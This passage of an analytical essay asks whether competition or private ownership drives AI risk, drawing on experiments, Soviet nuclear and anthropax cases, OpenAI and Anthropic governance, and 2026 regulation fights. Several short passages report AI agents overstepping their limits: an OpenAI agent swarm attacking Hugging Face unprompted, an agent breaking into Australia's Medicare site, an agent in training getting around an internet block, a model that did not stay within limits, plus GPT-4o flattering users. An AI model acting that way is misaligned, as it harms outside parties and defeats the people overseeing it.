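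On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.085 standard deviations. If we picked one person who competed and one who didn't at random, the competitor would have behaved worse about 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Results varied between designs far more than chance would explain. If the designs' true effects follow a bell curve, competition improved behaviour in about three out of ten. The half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly gave no clear evidence of harm.

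The people in these experiments took part online for small sums, and they weren't managers whose firm might fail. In a market, firms that behave badly may also grow at the others' expense, so we can't use these experiments to measure how strong that selection is. But the results make it unlikely that competition by itself corrupts everyone who takes part.

### What customers can see and have to bear

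In the studies of real industries, competition reduced harm when customers could notice the harm and would have suffered it themselves.

| Harm | Can customers notice it? | Do they bear it? | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty cars that pass a test | Sometimes, but they want the pass | Only a small part | More harm |
| Hospital deaths in the 1990s | Hardly | Yes | More harm |
| Hospital deaths after 2006 | Partly | Yes | Less harm |
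| Failures of banks with insured deposits | Hardly | Mostly not | Usually more risk |

This pattern rests on a few industries, and it is easy to find a pattern after seeing the results. We also can't infer from it what happens to every harm when rivals disappear. The monopoly garage has little reason to pass dirty cars, because it broke the rules only to win customers from rivals, but a monopoly that tracks its users still has a reason to, because advertisers pay for the data.

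Some AI harms meet the condition. If a coding assistant writes programs that crash, the programmer soon notices and can try another company's model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release, after users complained that it flattered them. Goldstein and Salib cite the episode as a sign that too much training on users' preferences makes a model less useful. Milder flattery might have stayed in the model, because a user who enjoys bad advice doesn't complain about it. Users also don't complain about a wrong medical answer that sounds right, unless somebody checks it and publishes the results.

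Many of the harms that worry critics of the AI industry fall on people who aren't its customers. Employers buy software to monitor their workers, and companies that pay to use a model rarely know who labelled its training data or what those people earned. More competition between AI companies could make these products cheaper and more widely used. Fewer rivals wouldn't help much either, as long as employers still wanted the software and cheap labelling still saved money.

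The largest risks meet neither part of the condition. Customers can't tell whether a developer spent six months or six days looking for dangerous faults, and if a model helped someone attack a power grid, most of the victims would be people who had never bought it. Having fewer rivals should weaken a developer's reason to cut testing, as it weakens a garage's reason to pass dirty cars, but the developer would still not have to pay for most of the damage. Customers also can't protect themselves by choosing carefully, because using only the safest model doesn't protect them from a disaster caused by another one.

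## Does harm fall when the developer is not a private company?

A merger removes rivals but leaves private owners in place. The Soviet Union was the opposite case, since it abolished private ownership of industry but still had a powerful rival. When Garrison Lovely shared his *Jacobin* article online, one reader objected that the Soviet Union had no capitalists, yet it built nuclear and biological weapons and had the disasters at Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl.

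The anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk supports the objection well, because it came from a Soviet military laboratory with no shareholders. The Soviet government had signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its own programme. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from the laboratory and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed the deaths on bad meat, but in 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in *Science* that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

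The race that led to this accident was partly imaginary, because the United States had given up biological weapons in 1969. Ken Alibek, once deputy head of the Soviet programme, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were lying. A mistaken belief that a rival is still competing can be enough to keep a race going.

Chernobyl is a weaker example because it was a civilian power station and had no foreign competitors for its customers. Tests at another Soviet plant in 1983 had shown that lowering the control rods, which should shut a reactor down, could briefly raise its power. The designers didn't fix the fault, and the operators at Chernobyl didn't understand the danger when they ran a test in April 1986. The disaster shows that this kind of negligence can happen without private owners, and apparently without rivals too.

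### Unaccountable power

A critic of corporate power can reply that Soviet officials, like corporate owners, put people at risk without having to answer to them. Some evidence supports this wider version of the political-economy account. Five days before the Sverdlovsk leak, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A private utility owned it, and there too the operators had received no proper warning of a known problem. But a strong containment building kept in most of the radioactive material, and within seven months a presidential commission had publicly criticised the owner, the manufacturer and the regulator. The Russian government took thirteen years to admit what had happened at Sverdlovsk.

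Whether a company or the state ran a plutonium plant also made little difference to how much it polluted. DuPont, which built and first ran the Hanford plant in Washington State, agreed to a profit of one dollar, and General Electric took over in 1946. The Soviet state ran its Mayak plant directly. In *Plutopia* (2013), the historian Kate Brown estimates that each plant released at least 200 million curies of radioactivity over about four decades.

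| | Private company in charge? | Foreign rival? | Open to outside scrutiny? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford | Yes, under government contract | Yes | Hardly | Severe pollution |
| Mayak | No | Yes | No | Severe pollution |
| Sverdlovsk | No | Yes, or so officials believed | No | At least 66 deaths |
| Three Mile Island | Yes | No | Yes | Little radiation escaped |
| Chernobyl | No | Not an important one | Hardly | Severe pollution and many deaths |

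The results fit differences in scrutiny better than differences in ownership or rivalry. But the reactors also had different designs, and five well-known cases can't represent the whole nuclear industry.

The wider account is also harder to test. The claim that private ownership makes dangerous technology more dangerous could be proved wrong, and the Soviet record counts against it. But nearly every large organisation has a hierarchy, so someone looking for unaccountable power after a disaster will usually find it. Researchers could make the wider account testable by rating nuclear plants on whether inspectors could close them and whether newspapers could report on them, before looking at the accident records. If the plants with low ratings had no more accidents than the others, that would count against the wider account.

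The corporate-power explanation could be revised to blame weak oversight rather than private ownership. Even if that version passed the test, its proponents would have to give up some of their case against corporations, because they would have to expect a private laboratory with strict inspectors to be safer than a government ministry with none. Proponents of the competition explanation can stretch it too, for instance by saying that Soviet ministries competed with each other for money.

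### Do governments want what firms want?

Lovely agreed that a socialist society would also face strong pressure to build human-level AI. He said he had been describing the current industry, in which the leading laboratories are all corporations. A firm that replaces workers saves their wages, whereas a government that allows this may gain growth and military strength but lose stability and popular support. He also thought governments were more likely than firms to pay to prevent a disaster, since firms can pass the cost on to everyone else.

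Suppose a disaster would do 100 units of damage, of which 1 falls on the company responsible, 29 on the rest of its country and 70 on other countries. The company would pay up to 1 unit to prevent it, while a government that cared about all its citizens would pay up to 30. That is a big improvement, but the government still ignores the 70 units that fall on other countries, and it may ignore more if it doesn't care about some of its own citizens.

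Another reader thought capitalism should speed up AI because AI depends on computers, and capitalism lets people own them and keep the income. A central planner could decide to spend 20% of national income on computers, but the officials would gain little from it personally. This reader saw that mostly as a point in capitalism's favour. The first reader agreed that capitalism probably speeds up AI, but doubted the difference was large enough to make the economic system the main way to think about extinction.

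The Soviet record partly supports the second reader. Planners invested heavily in factories and weapons they did not expect to own, so people can accumulate capital without a profit motive. They did worse with computers. From the early 1960s the scientist Viktor Glushkov promoted a nationwide computer network to manage the economy, but ministries that feared losing influence stopped it, as Benjamin Peters describes in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016). A government that wanted AI badly enough for military reasons might overrule such ministries, as Soviet leaders did to get a nuclear bomb.

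### OpenAI's non-profit board

OpenAI was a pure non-profit for its first three years. In December 2018 Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left the board, wrote in an email that OpenAI had no chance of staying relevant beside Google without billions of dollars a year. Three months later OpenAI created a for-profit arm and limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their money. Rivalry with Google seems to have driven this change more than investors did, although OpenAI's plans would have needed a lot of computing power even if Google had not existed.

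The non-profit's board kept legal control of OpenAI, so we can see whether that control was enough to make the company cautious. In February 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. In November 2022, under the same non-profit, it released ChatGPT. Helen Toner, a director at the time, later said that the board learned of the release on Twitter. Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* that OpenAI's managers had worried that a rival would release a chatbot first.

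In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Over 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which offered to hire them all. Many also stood to make money from a planned sale of shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman was back within five days. Although no shareholders could vote the directors out, they still needed the staff to run the company.

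Investors played a larger part in the next change. Those who invested in OpenAI in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if the company didn't restructure within two years, and SoftBank's offer of March 2025 had an earlier deadline. OpenAI dropped its plan to end the non-profit's control in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors and received about 26% of its shares. The restructuring also removed the limit on investors' returns. Investors largely set the timetable, but they could do so because OpenAI needed their money to keep up with its rivals.

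### Anthropic's trust

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that Anthropic had a version of its Claude model ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. Once OpenAI had released ChatGPT, Anthropic did not wait much longer, and it released Claude in March 2023.

In 2023 Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before it sold shares to the public, describes how the trust and the founders share control. The trust elects and removes a majority of the board (four of the seven directors). The seven founders together hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders can't outvote either group.

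Anthropic designed this structure to resist investors, and on paper it does so better than OpenAI's, but it has limits. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Each founder also has a financial stake, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists as more than 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce a benefit corporation's public purpose, so someone Claude harmed could sue over the harm but could not use that law to make the directors more careful.

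The structure also does not remove competitors. Anthropic warns in its filing that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with less constrained rivals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The article also reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the previous quarter's revenue. If Anthropic spent six extra months testing its next model and its rivals did not, it might lose many of the customers who want the newest model available.

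This makes Anthropic a useful case for comparing the two accounts. It should test for longer than rivals whose shareholders have more control if investors are the main cause of haste, but behave much as those rivals do if competition is. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Thezvi, however, thinks the filing shows that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does. Amodei's promise and Thezvi's reading would imply different choices if Anthropic had a model it didn't yet trust and a competitor was about to release a better one.

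### Paying for the computers

Anthropic sold its first public shares on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. It and some existing shareholders raised $81.3 billion, the most in any initial public offering, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares that employees and others may still receive. The shares closed that day at just over $97, 17% above the offering price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

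The money gives Anthropic some slack, but its contracts use up much of it. It has committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, while its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion.

| | Amount | Years of revenue at the third-quarter rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 September | $131.8 billion | 1.9 |
| Commitments due within 12 months | $69.8 billion | 1.0 |
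| Commitments due later | $825.6 billion | 12.2 |

Anthropic could pay the first year's commitments from the cash it had before the new money arrived, so it could afford to delay a model by several months. If it stopped growing for years, it could not pay for everything it has ordered unless it could cancel or resell much of it. A cloud company with such a contract can put pressure on a developer without a seat on its board. Google supplies Anthropic, invests in it and competes with it.

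OpenAI has had more trouble raising money. Altman called 2026 an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). The company instead sought about $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, and tried to close the deal before Anthropic's listing (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). By 1 December it wanted no more than $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the cut to weak investor interest.

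The two companies were competing for investors as well as customers, which makes it hard to separate pressure from owners and pressure from rivals. Industry insiders described both pressures to Axios in September for *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), and said that the race might be impossible to reconcile with safety. Mills writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have to keep improving their models to justify their valuations. She also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in AI spending over five years, and says that developers can earn a profit on it only by outpacing competitors.

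Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that people inside the companies keep asking themselves whether they should stop. If he is right, developers keep rushing even though some of their staff have serious doubts, which is what we would expect if the cause is structural. Kokotajlo is a critic of the industry, however, and Akshay Krishnaswamy of the software company Palantir told Mills that people can work out how to develop AI models safely.

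It would help to know whether investors punish caution. Before Anthropic's listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some might pay less for its shares because of its public purpose. The shares sold for more than the $70 to $78 Anthropic first proposed. Investors may have thought safety would be good for business, or expected the public purpose to make no difference. A better test would be how the share price moved on a day when Anthropic delayed an important model for safety reasons and its rivals did not.

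### State direction in China

The reader who brought up the Soviet Union also mentioned China, where he thought the state's priorities largely drive AI. The government published a plan in July 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and fear of falling behind the United States was an important reason for it. But private companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek build most of the leading Chinese models. China is therefore evidence of what happens when a government can overrule private owners, not of what happens when there are none.

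China's government can stop or delay companies' plans. In November 2020 it halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. The listing would have been the largest in history at the time. Since August 2023, developers have also had to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. Baidu introduced Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only at the end of August, after receiving approval. Google, by comparison, opened Bard to the public about six weeks after announcing it.

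This fits Lovely's view that governments care about stability. But the Chinese rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so the delay protected the government from embarrassing answers at least as much as it protected users from dangerous ones. Lovely had also heard that the Communist Party was less interested in human-level AI than in uses such as facial recognition, which help it stay in power. A government with those priorities might add less to the race but do more harm to protesters.

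DeepSeek is a better case than the government's own programme for separating the influence of outside investors from that of rivals. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 and paid for it through his hedge fund, so it had no outside investors when it released its R1 model in January 2025. Researchers at Cisco, an American technology company, tried 50 harmful requests on R1, and it refused none of them. OpenAI's o1-preview complied with 26% of such requests and Meta's largest Llama model with 96%. Having no outside investors evidently didn't make DeepSeek careful about misuse, though the test was small and covered only one kind of safety. The large gap between OpenAI and Meta, which both had investors and rivals, also suggests that a company's own choices matter a lot.

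Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025. It had no private owners, and its developers were under little pressure to compete. They published their training data and left out websites whose owners had objected to such use, even if the owners objected after the text was collected. A public developer therefore handled data better than most companies do. But Apertus was well behind the best commercial models, and its developers might have found it harder to leave out useful data if they had been trying to catch up.

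## Are firms trapped by the race or using it as a justification?

A developer that releases a poorly tested model can always say that its rivals left it no choice. That may be true, or it may be an excuse for something the developer wanted to do anyway. One way to find out is to propose a rule that would slow its rivals too and see whether the developer supports it. In the original testing table, each firm earns 1 when both cut testing and 3 when both test fully, so we would expect a trapped firm to welcome a law that makes both test. If each firm instead earned 3.5 when both cut testing, we would expect them to oppose the law or try to shape it to suit themselves.

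A firm can also welcome a rule because it hurts weaker competitors. Suppose a large developer earns 20 a year and a small one earns 2, and a new law makes each spend 3 a year on safety reports. The small developer can't afford this and closes, and the large one gains customers worth 5, leaving it 2 better off after paying for its own reports. It would support the law even if no rival had ever pushed it to do anything dangerous.

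Exempting small developers helps separate the two motives. The large developer would then pay 3 and gain no customers, so if it only wanted protection, it would turn against the law. If another large developer keeps it from being careful, it should still support the law, because the law would still apply to that rival.

To judge whether a firm's endorsement of a rule is evidence that it is trapped, we need to know what the rule requires, how it punishes firms that break it, and who enforces it. As an invented example, suppose that trapped firms and protection-seeking firms are equally common, and that 80% of the first kind and 60% of the second would endorse AI regulation in general. A firm's endorsement then raises the probability that it is trapped only from 50% to 57%. Now suppose that 70% of trapped firms, but only 10% of protection-seeking firms, would endorse a law that exempts small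 developers and lets an independent inspector stop training. Endorsing that law raises the probability from 50% to 88%.

A firm's opposition to a law can also be misleading evidence about whether it is trapped. A trapped firm may oppose a national law because the law would not bind foreign rivals, as some British mill owners may have done, or because the law is badly written.

### Calls for a rule

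Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its next model. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that the company had dropped the promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A firm trapped by the race would behave this way, since a lead would let it pause without falling behind. But investors had put $30 billion into Anthropic less than two weeks earlier, and they had their own reasons to dislike a promise to pause.

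Anthropic later offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. The offer doesn't show whether Anthropic is trapped by the race, because a firm that counted on a refusal would make the same offer as a trapped one.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. According to Fudenberg and Koh, they urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require. Many of them probably own shares in their employers, so what they asked for could cost them money. However, they did not speak for their companies, and signing a letter takes little effort.

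Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, left Anthropic before his stock options vested. On 8 September he wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" by rushing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself. His posts received over 100 million views, according to Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*.

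Coxon's sacrifice suggests that he meant what he said, but it doesn't show which explanation is right. Sharma and Monalisa, two researchers who wrote about his resignation, see support for both in it. In their view, each company can think of itself as responsible while the race as a whole remains irresponsible. They also ask why the firms that stand to gain from moving first should decide how fast to go. Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, which makes most sense if they could have acted otherwise.

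The companies' leaders soon joined in. On 9 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that OpenAI wanted binding regulation. Three days later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also cited a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, without being told to. He proposed that every frontier developer give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic adopted the first step on its own and asked governments to require it of other companies.

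Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would let developers take time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. A firm trapped by the race would want that, and so would a leading firm that wanted to keep its lead.

Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would limit misuse by customers but leave companies free to race inside their own laboratories, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running.

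### What companies did about actual laws

General statements are easy to make, so it is more useful to look at what companies did when legislators were considering a specific bill. California's 2024 bill, SB 1047, came close to the version with an exemption for small developers, because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and it would have allowed the state's attorney general to sue them.

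OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked legislators to remove a planned state agency and most penalties for conduct that had not yet caused harm. After legislators made some changes, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

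The bill would have applied to all the leading American developers, so the firms' opposition to it counts against the claim that only their rivals kept them from being more careful. It also counts against the idea that big firms always welcome regulation as a barrier to small ones. The simplest explanation is that the firms expected to lose money or freedom. They could reply that Chinese developers would have escaped the law, although in 2024 few people thought those developers were close behind.

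In Europe, OpenAI lobbied to soften the AI Act before it passed. In July 2025, the European Union published a voluntary code that developers of general-purpose models could follow to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. Meta had much the same rivals as the companies that signed, so rivalry alone can't explain its refusal.

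The companies also disagreed about whether American states should be able to regulate AI. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state laws if they voluntarily shared their models with the federal government. It warned that differing state laws could weaken the United States against China. A few months later, Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

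A company can reasonably prefer one national law to fifty different state laws. But the proposed ban on state AI laws came with no national safety rules, so it would have loosened the rules for every developer at once. That would not help a firm that wants its rivals to hold back. Amodei campaigned against the ban.

Donors then funded both sides of the argument in elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored a safety law for frontier models in New York. In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want more regulation.

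All of this happened before the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI's leaders may have changed their minds by September. One sign would be whether Brockman kept funding opponents of binding laws after OpenAI called for them.

### An accord without penalties

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord at the White House. It encourages companies to set up internal controls and hire an outside auditor, whose reports go to an independent committee. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg explained this committee is each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that ignores the accord. The accord also sets no limit on speed, so Gan doubts that it will slow the race.

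We can learn little about companies from their acceptance of a rule like this. It doesn't free a trapped firm, because its rivals can go on racing, and a profit-seeking firm loses almost nothing by accepting it. The companies also may not have chosen the weak terms. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump had already rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Görgen notes that the laboratories had just asked for rules at the UN Security Council, and that Amodei took suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to the Senate majority leader the day before the signing.

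Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been meeting since July to plan a private standards body, which they want to launch by early 2027. Altman told employees that the laboratories would have to create it without the government. Some critics would call this regulatory capture. If the government refuses to act, the body's standards may also be the only common rules available, provided that rivals can lawfully agree to them.

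The body would decide, among other things, how developers report incidents, and OpenAI's record on this is poor. Görgen writes that OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system. It told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Days later, it published its own reporting rules with a list of incidents that omitted the case. Rivalry might explain some of this secrecy, since no company wants to look less safe than its competitors. But even without rivals, OpenAI would have had customers, investors and regulators to worry about.

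### Amodei's proposed law

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out five principles for a federal law and describes what Anthropic has begun to do voluntarily. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, summarises the principles in detail. The law would require developers to assess risks before they train a new frontier model, use it internally or release it. It would also require them to publicly report serious incidents and to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

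| | White House accord | Anthropic's own measures | Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who follows it | Companies that signed, voluntarily | Anthropic | All companies at or near the frontier |
| Wait before a new model helps to improve the next | None | 14 days | About 60 to 90 days, longer if the regulator decides |
| Who checks | An auditor hired by the company | Anthropic and the evaluators it admits | Government or licensed auditors, and embedded evaluators |
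| Can an outsider stop training or release? | No | No | Yes |

A company that only wanted protection would have little reason to propose some of these measures. Anthropic's chief executive now wanted regulators to be able to stop training before any harm had occurred, though in 2024 the company had asked California to remove most penalties for conduct that had not yet caused harm. The proposal would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and a developer that obeyed the law could still have to pay for harm it caused through carelessness.

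The waiting period might help Anthropic's competitors. If it applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own 14-day wait does, a developer six months behind could keep working until it caught up. An incumbent that wanted to preserve its lead would prefer a rule that slowed the followers too. But the proposed law would also cover companies near the frontier, and a newcomer would find its audits harder to afford than Anthropic would.

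The essay's timing weakens the evidence. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out that the essay appeared as Anthropic was preparing for Democrats to take control of Congress in January 2027. A company that thinks a law is coming has good reason to propose one first, whether or not rivals have trapped it. Support for binding rules was stronger evidence in 2024 and 2025, when companies had a better chance of avoiding them.

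Some critics think the proposals suit Anthropic too well. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written after the first essay, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but argues that his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions. Karpf notes that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Such a law would cost Anthropic less than its rivals. This is a fair point, but it doesn't mean the law would be bad. A factory owner who already filters the factory's smoke will also support a law that requires filters, and the neighbours may be right to support it too.

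Karpf's objection to embedded evaluators is more specific. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator who sits beside those employees, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. If evaluators earn as much as the employees, the likely funders of their salaries have a stake in the company. Amodei had compared evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires those supervisors, and that without its power to impose fines, the arrangement would resemble the energy company Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to expose Enron's fraud.

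In his first essay, Amodei had asked governments to require evaluators. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his reason for starting without governments, that laws take time and AI is advancing quickly. Requiring evaluators by law would answer part of Karpf's objection, but it would not settle who pays them or where they work next.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports most of the five principles but worries that they will not bind companies in practice. He says companies could satisfy a duty to write risk reports without being candid in them, and that Anthropic already has one document to comply with a 2025 California law and another that describes its real policy. He also reports that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A company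 would protect its secrets this way whether it was worried about rivals or disliked scrutiny.

### Whose position would the rules protect?

Four days before the employees' letter in July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other organisations published their own letter, Open Weights and American AI Leadership. They wanted more people to use models that anyone can download and modify, and opposed restrictions that might slow development. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) explains the commercial interests on both sides. Nvidia and Microsoft probably expect open models to increase demand for their chips and cloud computing. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models and would lose customers to open ones, which they argued could be dangerous.

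Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* argues that the two letters lead to the same future. Open models would spread AI through workplaces and public services, while a few companies kept the most powerful systems and helped write the rules for them. Neither letter addresses who should own AI or whether the public may refuse it. The article claims only that the signatories shared the same assumptions, not that they conspired.

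One reply is that people can warn of a danger without first settling who should own the industry. The employees who wanted AI research to slow down were also asking for something that could reduce their employers' profits. But Truthout is right that pacing, as its supporters describe it, would not change who owns the companies. This is striking in Amodei's case. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a January essay in which he called AI companies themselves the "next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, because they control data centres and can influence millions of users. His five principles would give outsiders a say over when a company trains or releases a model, but would not make the company smaller or change who profits from it.

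Fudenberg and Koh cite Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow, who both warned in 2026 that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents. Horowitz and Doctorow want very different things. Horowitz co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, signed the Open Weights letter and helped fund Leading the Future. In *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), an interview published by his firm, he says open models are essential to security, innovation and competition, and discusses what would happen if a few laboratories came to dominate AI.

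Doctorow criticises the whole AI boom. In *‘The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI’* (Rozenshtein, Klonick and colleagues, 2026), a podcast about his book of that name, he argues that the investment bubble and the new working arrangements built on it matter more than what the technology can do. On his blog, Pluralistic, he writes that regulatory capture is hard to prove, because a regulator may fail through incompetence. He also criticises economists who conclude that governments should stop regulating because capture is inevitable. He would rather stop companies from growing more powerful than the state. The warning about incumbents can therefore support either fewer rules for AI or stronger rules against monopoly.

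The dispute over open models also shows how a safety rule could protect incumbents even if the danger is real. Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, as Truthout acknowledges. But Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* points out that a closed laboratory can cut off only its own customers, and that most developers of the strongest open models are outside Washington's reach. A ban on American open models would remove some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's competitors while leaving Chinese models available to download. A single safety standard for all models of the same ability would be harder to dismiss as a way to protect incumbents, although open developers might still have more trouble meeting it than closed ones.

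### What restraint cost in 2026

If competition traps a firm, slowing down alone should badly hurt it. OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down alone in 2026, which gives some evidence of how much room they had to do so.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a block on internet access, and OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models. Eight days later, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but in tests it did not reliably stay within its limits.

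Its rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

We don't know how many customers OpenAI lost because of the pauses. The valuation it sought from investors had fallen by about 11% by 1 December. The pauses probably caused only part of that drop, because Anthropic's listing was competing for the same investors. Even the full drop, though a lot of money, would not threaten OpenAI's survival.

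OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and a second attack like the one on Hugging Face could have led to lawsuits and new laws. A monopolist might have shelved the model too. The episode shows that a leading developer can delay a model for a few months, but not that it would do so to prevent harm that fell only on outsiders.

Anthropic had already shown restraint by holding back Mythos, its most capable model, from February to June. Tech Trenches recounts that in October, Amodei wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. Anthropic still went on to hold the largest initial public offering in history. Holding Mythos back may even have helped by making the company look trustworthy and its model powerful.

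In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so it could improve the model's security and alignment. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. He called the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

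Tech Trenches is unimpressed by Anthropic's announcement of a training delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check when training starts, and Anthropic alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble, so the earlier disclosure makes the delay more believable, but it also means the announcement contained less news than the headlines suggested. Smaller experiments continued in the meantime, so Anthropic may make up some of the lost time.

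Its shares rose about 5% on the day of the essay. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason, so we can't say investors rewarded caution, but they evidently didn't see six weeks as a serious loss.

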